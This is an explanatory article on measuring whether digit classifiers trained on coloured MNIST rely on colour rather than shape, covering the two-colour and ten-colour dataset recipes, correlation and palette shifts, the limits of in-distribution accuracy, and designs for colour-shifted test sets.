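# Measuring whether a digit classifier relies on colour: test accuracy under colour shift

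## Coloured digits and the colour shortcut

Accuracy under colour shift is the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly after a change in the colours or in how colours go with labels. Researchers measure it to find out whether a classifier trained on coloured digits recognises them by shape or only by colour.

The digits come from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of digits handwritten by US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students. Each picture measures 28 by 28 pixels and has a label, the digit from 0 to 9 that it shows. MNIST has a fixed split into a training set of 60,000 pictures and a test set of 10,000. A classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns a label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters, so that its answers on the training set match the labels as closely as possible. The test set is not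 used in training, so it can be used to check the classifier's answers on new pictures.

The ordinary way to train is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It picks the classifier *f* with the smallest average error over the *n* training pictures:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its label, and ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the label. If the pictures come from several sources, ERM pools them and minimises the average loss over the pool. The formula has no term for shape, so the classifier can use any property of a picture that lowers this average.

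### What a shortcut is

Suppose that every 7 in a training set is green and no other digit is. The rule "green means 7" then identifies every 7 correctly without using its shape, but it misses a red 7 and labels a green 3 as a 7. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut: a decision rule that does well on test data of the same kind as the training data and fails on data that differ from them systematically. A colour shortcut is a decision rule that predicts the label from colour because the two went together in the training data. This training set fits the colour rule and a rule based on shape equally well, and the shape rule is the intended one only because people want the classifier to use shape.

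The term "shortcut" has no agreed formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, count three usages. Some researchers mean a feature that works on familiar data and fails under a shift, as above, while others mean a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or one that tiny adversarial changes to the input can upset. Li and colleagues propose their own definition, which can be used to measure reliance on colour. In a task with two classes and two colours, where the digit always determines the true label, it uses one set of image pairs with different colours but the same class, and another with the same colour but different classes. The score for each set is the fraction of pairs in which the classifier gives both images the same answer, minus the fraction in which both images have the same true label. The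 shortcut bias is half the gap between the two scores. A classifier that uses only colour scores 0 − 1 = −1 on the pairs with different colours and 1 − 0 = 1 on the pairs with a shared colour, so its bias is 1. A classifier that uses only shape scores 0 on both sets, so its bias is 0. Under this definition, colour is a shortcut only relative to another feature and for a particular classifier.

### Why researchers paint digits

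Shortcuts also occur in photographs, where they are harder to identify. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the classifier relies on the landscape instead of the animal and fails on a cow on a beach. The beach picture differs from the pasture pictures in colour and light, and perhaps in the animal's distance and pose, so it takes some work to find out which difference caused the error.

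Painted digits avoid the problem. MNIST is grey, so the experimenter adds all the colour in a painted copy. The experimenter knows that shape is the intended cue and colour is not, and can repaint a digit without altering its stroke. If the classifier's answer then changes, the new colour caused it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, planted colour in MNIST for a related reason. The makers of standard datasets take pains to give training and test sets the same distribution, which hides the failure that Kim and colleagues wanted to study.

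Geirhos and colleagues, citing a personal communication, retell a laboratory story in which the experimenters did not know in advance which cue their rats were using. The rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was odd because rats have crude colour vision at best. They were actually smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell.

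Researchers still use the method, and not only on digits. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds coloured patches or an overall tint to pictures of clothing, with a cue that matches the class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studies software agents that choose between a web search and a Python interpreter. It keeps the same 1,000 training questions throughout and plants one cue per training run, so that any difference in the choice of tool can be attributed to that cue.

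### The two-colour recipe

Arjovsky and colleagues built the dataset that they named Colored MNIST in four steps.

1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 1 if it is 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label *y*, the one that counts in training and in scoring.
3. Copy the final label into a colour number *z*, but flip the copy with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
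4. Paint the digit red if *z* is 1 and green if *z* is 0.

An environment, often called a domain, is a set of images made with one fixed strength of association between colour and label. Arjovsky and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include different places, times or measuring conditions. The environments of painted digits differ only in the flip probability in step 3.

A handwritten 7 in the first training environment gets the preliminary label 1 because it belongs to the upper half of the digits. With probability 0.25 the label is flipped to 0, and the image then counts as class 0 even though it shows a 7. If the label stays 1, the colour number matches it with probability 0.8, which makes the 7 red, and differs from it with probability 0.2, which makes the 7 green. With the same label, the 7 would be red with probability 0.9 in the second training environment but only 0.1 in the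 test environment, where it is usually green.

Multiplying the probabilities gives what becomes, on average, of a thousand 7s in each environment:

| Final label and colour of the 7 | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1, red | 600 | 675 | 75 |
| Label 1, green | 150 | 75 | 675 |
| Label 0, green | 200 | 225 | 25 |
| Label 0, red | 50 | 25 | 225 |

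A 7's colour follows its final label even when that label is wrong, so most 7s with label 0 are green in training. Colour therefore matches the label more often than it matches the digit's shape. In the first training environment, 800 of the thousand 7s have the colour that matches their final label, while only 650 are red, the colour that matches their shape.

The flips in step 2 are label noise that Arjovsky and colleagues added deliberately. Because of them, shape is an imperfect predictor: the half to which the digit belongs agrees with the final label for only 75% of images in every environment. Colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other. Colour is therefore the better predictor during training, and a method that only reduces training error will tend to use it. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label for only 10% of images,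 and ordinary training fails there.

Arjovsky and colleagues made two training environments, although one would have been enough to plant the colour, because their training method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), needs more than one. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, so that one classifier on top of those features is the best available in each. Colour fails this condition because it agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. By 2022 they had conceded in a note to the paper that making the idea work at scale "remains a thorny problem".

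Later papers follow the same recipe but sometimes change the number of training sets or how they report the link between colour and label. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) uses one training set, with a flip probability of 0.1, and a test set with 0.9. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) describes its three environments by "correlations" of +0.9, +0.8 and −0.9. These figures fit the recipe if they are rates of agreement between colour and label, with the sign showing the direction, but not if they are correlation coefficients. When the labels are equally common, a flip probability *p* gives a coefficient of 1 − 2*p*, so the recipe's flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 give 0.8, 0.6 and −0.8. Anyone who rebuilds the data from the stated correlations should check which is meant. The dataset's name does not identify the version used, since many variants share it, including one with only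 zeros and ones in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026).

### Ten digits, ten colours

The other common design keeps all ten digit classes and does not change the labels. Kim and colleagues chose ten distinct colours and assigned one to each digit as its mean colour. They painted the digit in each training image with a shade drawn from a normal distribution around its mean colour. For each test image, they picked one of the ten mean colours at random, regardless of the digit, and then drew the shade in the same way. The variance of the shades, which they set between 0.02 and 0.05, controls the strength of the shortcut. With a small variance, the ten colours stay distinct and colour nearly determines the digit in the training images, while a larger variance makes the colours overlap.

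In that version every training image has a shade of its own digit's colour. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, set the strength by instead letting a small share of the training images break the pattern. They call an image bias-aligned if the unintended rule classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if it does not. For coloured digits, an image is colour-aligned if it has the colour that usually went with its label in training, and colour-conflicting if it does not. If 7s are mostly blue in training, a blue 7 is colour-aligned and an orange 7 is colour-conflicting.

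Nam and colleagues used training sets with 95%, 98%, 99% and 99.5% aligned images. *CosFairNet* (2024) gives counts for a dataset of this type with 55,000 training images. At a nominal 1% of conflicting images, 491 conflict and 54,509 are aligned. At 0.5%, 249 conflict, or about 25 for each digit. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2026) uses the same four percentages for small photographs in which the label is associated with the type of image corruption instead of colour. Its digit images have the colour in the background instead of the stroke. Nam and colleagues tested on a set with equally many images for every pairing of digit and colour, so 10% of them are aligned. This is the share expected by chance with ten colours, which means that colour and digit are not associated in the test set.

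The same terms apply to the two-colour recipe if alignment is judged by the final label rather than the digit. For example, a green 7 whose label has been flipped to 0 is colour-aligned, because green was associated with label 0 in training. Colour-aligned images make up 80% and 90% of the two training environments and 10% of the test environment. The test set of Nam and colleagues is also 10% colour-aligned, but here that share is a reversal of the training association, because chance would give 50% with two colours.

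The designs also differ in what could steer a classifier away from colour. In the ten-colour set, shape predicts the label perfectly, apart from the odd illegible or mislabelled digit, while colour fails on the few conflicting images. A method that emphasises those images could therefore learn to rely on shape. The conflicting images in the two-colour set don't help in this way, because shape contradicts the label more often than colour does. The evidence against colour there is that the strength of its association with the label changes between environments, which ERM misses because it pools the data.

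### Two ways for colours to shift

In both designs, the test images have the same colours as the training images, but how often each colour goes with each label changes. This is a correlation shift. A palette shift changes the colours themselves, either to shades that did not occur in training or to grey. For example, a classifier might train on red and green digits and be tested on blue and yellow ones. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out images whose colours go with the labels as they did in training. Colour-shifted accuracy is accuracy on held-out images after a correlation shift, a palette shift, or both.

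The distinction follows a more general one by Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, who separate correlation shift from what they call diversity shift, the appearance of features that only one of the two datasets contains. Palette shift is the case of diversity shift in which the new feature is a colour. Ye and colleagues define a size for each shift. Let *p* stand for probabilities in the training data and *q* for probabilities in the test data. For a feature *z* with a handful of values, such as colour, their integrals become sums:

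$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \text{ in both}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y}\big|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)\big| \qquad\quad D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{z \text{ in one only}} \big|p(z)-q(z)\big|$$

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. In the two-colour recipe, if the two training environments are pooled in equal parts and the two labels are equally common, red and green each make up half of the training data and half of the test data, so the square root is ½ for each colour. Label 1 applies to 85% of the red training images but only 10% of the red test images. The gap is 0.75 for each label, or 1.5 in total, and it is the same for green. The correlation shift is therefore ½ × (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5) = 0.75. The diversity shift is 0, because neither colour is new. If the test digits are all grey instead, the correlation shift is 0 and the diversity shift is 1. Ye and colleagues estimate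 the shifts from features that a neural network extracts, so their measured values may differ from those calculated by hand.

By the formal definition, any colour absent from the training set is new, even a slightly lighter red that a classifier may well treat as red. In the design of Kim and colleagues, shades scatter around ten mean colours, so a shade's familiarity is a matter of degree. The two shifts also affect a colour shortcut differently. After a correlation shift, a rule learned from red and green still gives a definite answer for red, but that answer is wrong for most images in the two-colour test environment. The same rule doesn't determine an answer for a blue digit, so the prediction depends on how the particular network treats blue.

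## Why accuracy on familiar colours cannot show whether colour is used

A held-out test set in the familiar colours consists mostly of colour-aligned images, with few or no colour-conflicting ones. A classifier that relies only on colour will label the aligned images correctly and the conflicting ones incorrectly. In-distribution accuracy is an average over the whole set, so these few errors hardly lower it.

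### One score for two groups of images

Let *r* be the share of aligned images in a test set. If a classifier has accuracy A_aligned on those images and A_conflicting on the others, its accuracy on the whole set is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = r\,A_{\text{aligned}} + (1-r)\,A_{\text{conflicting}}$$

For a single test set, the formula is only arithmetic. It becomes useful if the two group accuracies stay the same when *r* changes, because they then determine the classifier's accuracy at every strength of association between colour and label.

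The main condition for them to stay the same is that the images within each combination of label and colour come from the same distribution as before. The green 3s in the new test set, for example, must be of the same sort as those in the old one. The combinations must also keep their relative sizes within each group. Suppose red 7s and red 1s both conflict with the training colours, and a classifier does well on the red 7s and badly on the red 1s. A test set with more red 1s and fewer red 7s then lowers A_conflicting even if *r* is unchanged.

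The two-colour recipe meets both requirements. Colour depends only on the final label and a random flip, so the mix of digits among, say, red images with label 1 is the same in every environment. The flip is equally likely for both labels, which keeps the relative sizes fixed. Ten-colour sets meet both requirements too if the digits stay equally common and the conflicting images take the nine other colours equally often.

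A palette shift does not meet the condition. If the training digits are red and green, a blue 7 is a combination that the familiar test set does not contain, and the formula has no term for it. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) makes a similar distinction in explaining why in-distribution tests fail, using hair colour as the example. A model trained on pictures with only black hair gave lower probabilities when all the hair was grey, a shift the formula does not cover. When the test pictures instead reversed the training association between hair colour and gender, which the formula does cover, the model's predictions reversed too.

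Acc(*r*) is linear in *r* with slope A_aligned − A_conflicting, which is large for a classifier that depends on colour. In-distribution accuracy gives only one point on this line, so it cannot determine the slope. For example, a classifier could score 98.8% at *r* = 0.99 by classifying 99.8% of the aligned images and none of the conflicting ones correctly, or by classifying 98.8% of the aligned images and all of the conflicting ones correctly.

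### A worked example

Take two hypothetical classifiers, X and Y, trained on ten digits in ten colours. X labels 99.5% of aligned images correctly but only 30% of conflicting ones, so it relies heavily on colour. Y gets 98.5% and 95%, so it relies mostly on shape. The formula gives these accuracies:

| Share of aligned images, *r* | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 96.0% | 98.3% |
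| 0.50 | 64.8% | 96.8% |
| 0.10 | 37.0% | 95.4% |

At *r* = 0.99, X is more accurate than Y overall. It is one point better on the aligned images and 65 points worse on the conflicting ones, but aligned images are 99 times as common. When the experimenter picks each image's colour at random from the ten, *r* falls to 0.1, and X scores about 37% while Y scores about 95%.

The two lines cross at *r* = 65/66, or about 0.985. The ranking on familiar colours therefore depends on what share of conflicting images the experimenter happened to include. X scores higher when 0.5% or 1% of the images conflict, and Y scores higher when 2% or 5% do.

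More test images of the same kind would not show whether a classifier uses colour, because they would only make the estimate of the same average more precise. On 10,000 images at *r* = 0.99, each classifier's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. X's lead of 0.34 points is about twice the standard error of the difference, assuming the two measurements are independent. This is moderate evidence that X, which relies on colour, is the more accurate classifier on images of this kind.

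An evaluator could instead score the conflicting images in the familiar test set separately. This does reveal the difference between X and Y, but 10,000 images at *r* = 0.99 include only about 100 conflicting ones. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *n* images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With *n* = 100 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy *a* is largest, at 5 percentage points, when *a* is one half. It is 4.6 points for X and 2.2 for Y, so 100 images are enough to tell 30% from 95% but not to tell 90% from 95% with any confidence. There are 90 ways to pair a digit with a wrong colour, so the set holds about one image of each pairing and cannot show whether the errors are limited to certain colours.

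### When colour predicts the label perfectly or almost perfectly

How much in-distribution accuracy misleads depends on how well colour and shape each predict the label. Consider two hypothetical classifiers, one colour-only and one shape-only. The colour-only classifier has accuracy *r*. The shape-only classifier has the same accuracy *s* on both groups, so its overall accuracy is *s* whatever *r* is. The colour-only classifier therefore has higher in-distribution accuracy whenever *r* is greater than *s*.

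If colour predicts the label perfectly, *r* is 1 and A_conflicting drops out of the formula. The colour-only classifier scores 100%, and so does the shape-only classifier if every digit is legible. If some digits are not, the shape-only classifier scores slightly less. In-distribution accuracy is therefore either the same for both classifiers or slightly higher for the colour-only one. Adding more test images with familiar colours cannot change this, because colour and shape indicate the same label in all of them.

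When colour predicts the digit almost perfectly, in-distribution accuracy only weakly separates a shape-only classifier from a colour-only one. A flawless shape-only classifier scores one percentage point higher than the colour-only one at *r* = 0.99, and half a point higher at *r* = 0.995. A shape-only classifier that misreads 1.5% of digits scores lower than the colour-only one in both cases.

The most accurate classifier on familiar data would use both shape and colour. Suppose that *r* is 0.99, the digits are equally common, and an image has the colour of the 4s and a shape somewhere between a 4 and a 9. A 4 has that colour with probability 0.99, and a 9 has it with probability 0.01/9, or about 0.0011. The colour therefore favours 4 by 891 to 1, so the best answer is 4 unless the shape favours 9 by more than that. Using colour this way raises accuracy on familiar data even for a classifier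 that reads most shapes well.

The few conflicting images in the training set could steer a classifier towards shape, but do not always do so. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models fail even on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to succeed. It analyses linear classifiers trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, and traces the failure to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation produces in the training data. A classifier may therefore come to depend on colour even though a shape rule would fit every training image.

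### When the labels are noisy

In the two-colour recipe of Arjovsky and colleagues, the wrong rule, which uses only colour, is ten points more accurate on familiar data than the rule that uses only shape. When the two training environments are pooled in equal parts, the colour rule's accuracy *r* is 0.85, the average of 0.8 and 0.9, while label noise limits the shape rule's accuracy *s* to 0.75.

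One might expect a classifier that combines the cues to do better still, but it does not. Treat the two labels as equally common. For a given final label, colour and shape are independent, because separate random flips determine whether each agrees with it. The evidence from the two cues then adds up on the scale of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds for one label over the other:

$$\text{colour: } \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73 \qquad\qquad \text{shape: } \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 = 1.10$$

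If a digit from the upper half is red, shape and colour both indicate label 1. Their log-odds add up to 2.83, a probability of about 94%. If the digit is green, shape indicates label 1 and colour indicates label 0. The difference of 0.63 favours label 0, with a probability of about 65%. The best answer is therefore always the label that colour indicates. Shape changes how confident the classifier should be but not which label it should choose, so the best possible accuracy on the pooled data is exactly 85%, the same as for the colour-only classifier.

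In the test environment *r* is 0.1, so the colour-only classifier scores 10%, while the shape-only one still scores 75%.

The same calculation helps to explain an experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022). The usual three environments have associations of +90%, +80% and −90%, and the baseline methods did well on the first two and badly on the reversed one. Adding a fourth environment at +70% left a wide gap between the worst and the median accuracy across environments. Adding one at −80% instead made the gap much smaller.

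Suppose −80% means that colour agrees with the label for 20% of images, and that the labels have the recipe's 25% noise. A method tested on the −90% environment then trains on the other three. If these include the +70% environment, colour agrees with the label for 80% of the pooled images and shape for 75%. If they include the −80% environment instead, colour agrees for only 63%, so the best rule on the pooled data follows shape. On this reading, the methods could follow shape without becoming any better at rejecting shortcuts.

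*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment on detecting buses and trucks in photographs. Raising the strength of the association between colour and category from 0.75 to 0.9 increased accuracy for trucks by 4.2% and improved scores on test sets with the same bias. On an unbiased test set, however, mean average precision for trucks, a standard score for object detectors, fell by 21%.

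### The case for trusting in-distribution accuracy

Many researchers nevertheless use in-distribution accuracy as a guide to performance on shifted data, and they have good evidence for it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the two accuracies across more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model as a point, with accuracy on familiar data on one axis and on shifted data on the other. They scaled both axes with the probit transform, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which spreads out accuracies close to 0% and 100%.

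On many shifts the points lay almost on a straight line. One test used 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a new test set that other researchers had built to resemble the original. The fit had an R² of 0.997, so the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in transformed accuracy on the new set. For 162 models that classified satellite images and were tested on images from later years, R² was 0.984. Accuracy often fell after the shift, but the models that were better before it were still better afterwards. On CIFAR-10, changing the size of the model, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line rather than away from it.

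These results are compatible with the example of X and Y. By the formula, one classifier's lead over another at any *r* is a weighted average of its leads on aligned and conflicting images. If it is better on both, it is ahead at every *r*, as one would expect when classifiers differ mainly in how well they recognise shapes. If they differ mainly in how much they rely on colour, the one that relies on it more is better on aligned images and worse on conflicting ones, so the ranking can reverse as *r* changes.

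Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of why the line appears, and its assumptions help to show where the line should fail. In their model there are two classes, and the data for each class scatter evenly around a mean in a space of *d* dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance of the means from the origin by α and the scatter by γ, and it also moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

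$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy})$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. In a space with many dimensions, such a direction has almost nothing to do with the features that the classifier uses. Miller and colleagues note that the relation can become highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction.

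Reversing the colours of painted digits requires no knowledge of a particular model, but the direction of the change isn't random either, because it alters the cue that models were rewarded for using during training. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect the line on a reversed test set.

### Evidence that the two accuracies can move in opposite directions

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions, including Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy on images from a new hospital.

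In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) examined the same dataset. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training and retrained the last layer of each, with ten further seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. Among retrained versions of the same network, accuracy on the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy on the familiar ones rose. The variation was small, so they also trained sets of classifiers with an added penalty that pushed the members of each set to use different features. The inverse pattern then became obvious, although it appeared alongside one in which both accuracies rose together. This suggests that as a model fits the familiar data more closely, its accuracy on the new hospital improves up to some point and then declines.

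The choice of models can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the trend disappeared and the points formed a vertical band. An earlier large study had found the same band and reported no trade-off. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations, to different extents, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the background is associated with the type of bird. Selecting models or hyperparameters only by in-distribution accuracy may discard the models that do best after the shift.

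In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) split coloured digits into two classes, as in the two-colour recipe, but flipped the training labels at several rates. They trained small three-layer networks, with widths from 16 to 2,048, on two environments with associations between colour and label of 0.35 and 0.7. They minimised the average loss over the two environments and trained until the networks made no errors on the training data. The test set had an association of 0.1 and no label noise. With little label noise in training, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the test set rose together across the networks. With more noise, the networks that did better on familiar data did worse on the test set.

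The strength of the colour shortcut is unclear. If 0.35 and 0.7 are rates of agreement, colour agrees with the label for 52.5% of the pooled training images and is almost useless as a cue. If they are the shares of images whose colour copies the label, with the rest coloured at random, the pooled agreement is about 76%. On either reading, shape predicts the label better than colour does when the labels have no noise, so it is unsurprising that the two accuracies rose together in that case.

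Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to memorisation. A network that makes no training errors must also reproduce the flipped labels. Shape cannot account for those labels, so the network has to use irrelevant image features, which may change at test time. The researchers tested this idea with about 400 models on satellite images, where 90% of the training set followed a fixed pairing of region and label. With half the labels subject to noise, the two accuracies were inversely related among models that fitted the training data perfectly. They were positively related among models that had not fitted all the noisy labels, and also when there was no noise. Label noise without the regional association produced almost no correlation. In these experiments, the inverse relation appeared only when the training data contained a shortcut and the models memorised the noise.

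But memorisation cannot be the only cause. In the calculation for the two-colour recipe, colour is the best predictor even without memorisation, because the noise makes shape less reliable than colour. Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations without adding label noise. They prove for a simple linear model that, if the shift is large enough, adding one more spurious feature reduces the error on familiar data and increases it on shifted data.

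### Which pattern to expect

Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the shift determines which pattern appears. Most useful features stay useful under a mild shift, so the two accuracies rise together. As the shift grows, more of these features become misleading, and the relation can weaken or reverse. The researchers describe this ordering as informal and say it is difficult to estimate how often inverse correlations occur.

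Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that under these conditions, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy under the shift should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited do show one. They conclude that these benchmarks are probably unsuitable for measuring reliance on shortcuts, and that the success of ordinary training on them is little evidence of whether shortcuts do harm. A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the shift must reverse the non-causal correlation or make it a sufficiently weak signal. The test environment of the two-colour recipe is built to reverse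 the correlation.

This argument limits what can be inferred from accuracy on the line but does not refute the finding. Someone who expects only mild shifts, like those between the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets, can still reasonably prefer the model with higher in-distribution accuracy. But that accuracy is not evidence about which features the model uses.

Teney and colleagues doubt that more training data will solve the problem, because more samples from a biased distribution have the same bias. A million digits coloured by the two-colour recipe would still make colour the better predictor. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, however, Salaudeen describes a tendency in the field to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment.

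Even a test set that contains harmful shifts can show accuracy on the line when scored as a whole. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a method to search shifted test sets for coherent subsets on which the positive correlation does not hold, and found such subsets in widely used benchmarks. The formula for aligned and conflicting images shows how this can happen. If most of the shifted images are still aligned, the overall score depends mainly on A_aligned, so it can rise even as the model gets worse on the conflicting images. Researchers have to search for the conflicting group in photographs, but they know the colour and label of every painted digit, so they can score the two groups separately.

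## Building the colour-shifted test set

To build a colour-shifted test set, an experimenter takes digits the classifier has not seen and colours them so that colour no longer indicates the label as it did in training. Researchers use six main kinds of set. For each, the score of a colour-only classifier is a useful reference point. The scores below assume ten equally common digits, each with its own colour in training, and a colour-only classifier that has learned those ten pairings perfectly.

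| Test set | How the experimenter paints the held-out digits | Accuracy of a colour-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0 and 9 swap colours, 1 and 8 swap, and so on | 0% |
| Permuted | Digits exchange colours in some other fixed way | 0%, plus 10 points for each digit that keeps its colour |
| Uncorrelated | Each image gets one of the ten colours at random | 10% |
| Drifted | Every colour moves by the same amount | 100% for a slight drift, unpredictable for a large one |
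| New colours | Every colour is one that training did not include | 10% if colour is independent of the digit, otherwise unpredictable |
| Greyscale | The digits keep their original grey | 10%, because every image gets the same answer |

The reversed, permuted and uncorrelated sets keep the training colours, so they apply a correlation shift. The drifted, new-colour and greyscale sets apply a palette shift.

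### Reversed and permuted colours

With two colours, reversing the association means swapping them. Arjovsky and colleagues swap them for most but not all images in their test environment, so a classifier that uses only colour scores 10% there instead of 0%. With ten colours, there are many ways to give every digit a wrong colour, and the reversal in the table is one of them. If the number of classes is odd, the same reversal leaves the middle class with its original colour.

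*Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports a test with inverted colours in which an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.2%. Random guessing would give 10%, so a network that scores this low must be recognising the colours and answering with the digits they went with in training. Accuracy far below chance is therefore the clearest sign of a colour shortcut that any of these test sets can give. The paper's own method, which penalises explanations of the network's predictions that give weight to colour, reached 31.0%. A competing method scored 10.0%, the same as guessing, so its network may have stopped following colour without learning to read the digits.

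Papers do not always make clear how the test colours were rearranged. *Right for the Right Concept* (2020) describes them as "shuffled or inverted" and reports that a simple network with 100% accuracy on the training set scored 23% on the test set. A classifier using only colour would score 0% if the colours were inverted and 10% if they were shuffled at random from image to image, so less of the 23% would have to come from shape if they were shuffled. The paper is clearer about one error, where a 0 had the colour of the training nines and the network labelled it a 9.

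A random permutation of the colours often leaves some digits with their own colour. On average one digit in ten keeps its colour, and only about 37% of permutations change the colour of all ten. The experimenter should therefore check the permutation and draw another if any digit has kept its colour.

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft, seems to show the effect with photographs in place of colours. In training, each digit class appeared as black silhouettes on its own small group of background photographs. One test set, seen-shuffle, kept the photographs but permuted the groups among the digit classes. Hidayat also measured the background-follow rate, the share of these images that the network classified as the digit paired with that background in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, a small convolutional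 network had an accuracy of 71.3% and a follow rate of 26.9%. Averaging the predictions of eight such networks raised the accuracy to 88.4% and lowered the follow rate to 16.3%.

The last two figures add up to 104.7%, so at least 4.7% of the answers matched both the digit and its background. That is possible only when the two belong to the same class, so at least 4.7% of the shuffled images kept a background from their own class. Even a shape-only classifier would appear to follow the background on those images, so the 16.3% overstates how much the networks still relied on the background.

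A single permutation also tests only ten of the 90 ways to pair a digit with a wrong colour, and the choice of permutation can affect the score. A carelessly written 4 is more likely to be misclassified as a 9 when it has the colour of the 9s than as a 0 when it has the colour of the 0s. A permutation that swaps colours between similar digits therefore tends to give lower scores.

A reversed set with two colours has another weakness, because a classifier can score well on it by using colour backwards. In the two-colour recipe's test environment, a classifier that always predicted the opposite of the label associated with a digit's colour in training would score 90%, while one that used only shape could score at most 75%. Such a classifier would be detectable on an uncorrelated set, because no rule based on colour alone does better than chance there.

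### Familiar colours that are independent of the digit

*Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) assigned each test image one of the training colours at random, as Kim and colleagues did. With 10,000 test images and 100 pairings of digit and colour, each pairing gets about 100 images, give or take ten. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) instead gave every pairing the same number of images, as Nam and colleagues did. Equal numbers allow every pairing to be scored with similar precision.

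Bahng and colleagues coloured the background rather than the digit. For comparison, they trained a network that was nearly a colour-only classifier. Each of its filters covered a single pixel, so its output depended on which colours an image contained but hardly on how they were arranged. It scored 100% on images with the training association and 10.0% on the uncorrelated set, matching the predictions in the table. An ordinary network with filters of 7 by 7 pixels also scored 100% on images with the training association. On the uncorrelated set, it scored 10.4% when 99.9% of the training images had their digit's colour, 33.4% at 99.7%, 72.1% at 99.5% and 89.1% at 99%. Its score at 99.9% was hardly better than the single-pixel network's. If all 60,000 MNIST training images were used, about 60 conflicted with the association at 99.9% and about 600 at 99%.

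Nam and colleagues also made a second test set by removing the aligned images from their uncorrelated set. This leaves only conflicting images, on which a colour-only classifier scores 0%. After training with 99.5% aligned images, their ordinary network scored 35.34% on the full uncorrelated set and 28.15% on the conflicting images. The formula for Acc(*r*) explains the difference, since a network that gets every aligned image and 28.15% of the conflicting ones right should score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 28.15%, or 35.3%, on the full set.

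A middling score on an uncorrelated set could also mean that the digits are hard to read. Nam and colleagues checked this by training the same kind of network without the association between colour and digit and testing it on the same set. It scored 96.41%, against 50.34% for the network trained on a set with 99% aligned images. The digits were therefore legible, and the 46-point drop came from the association in training.

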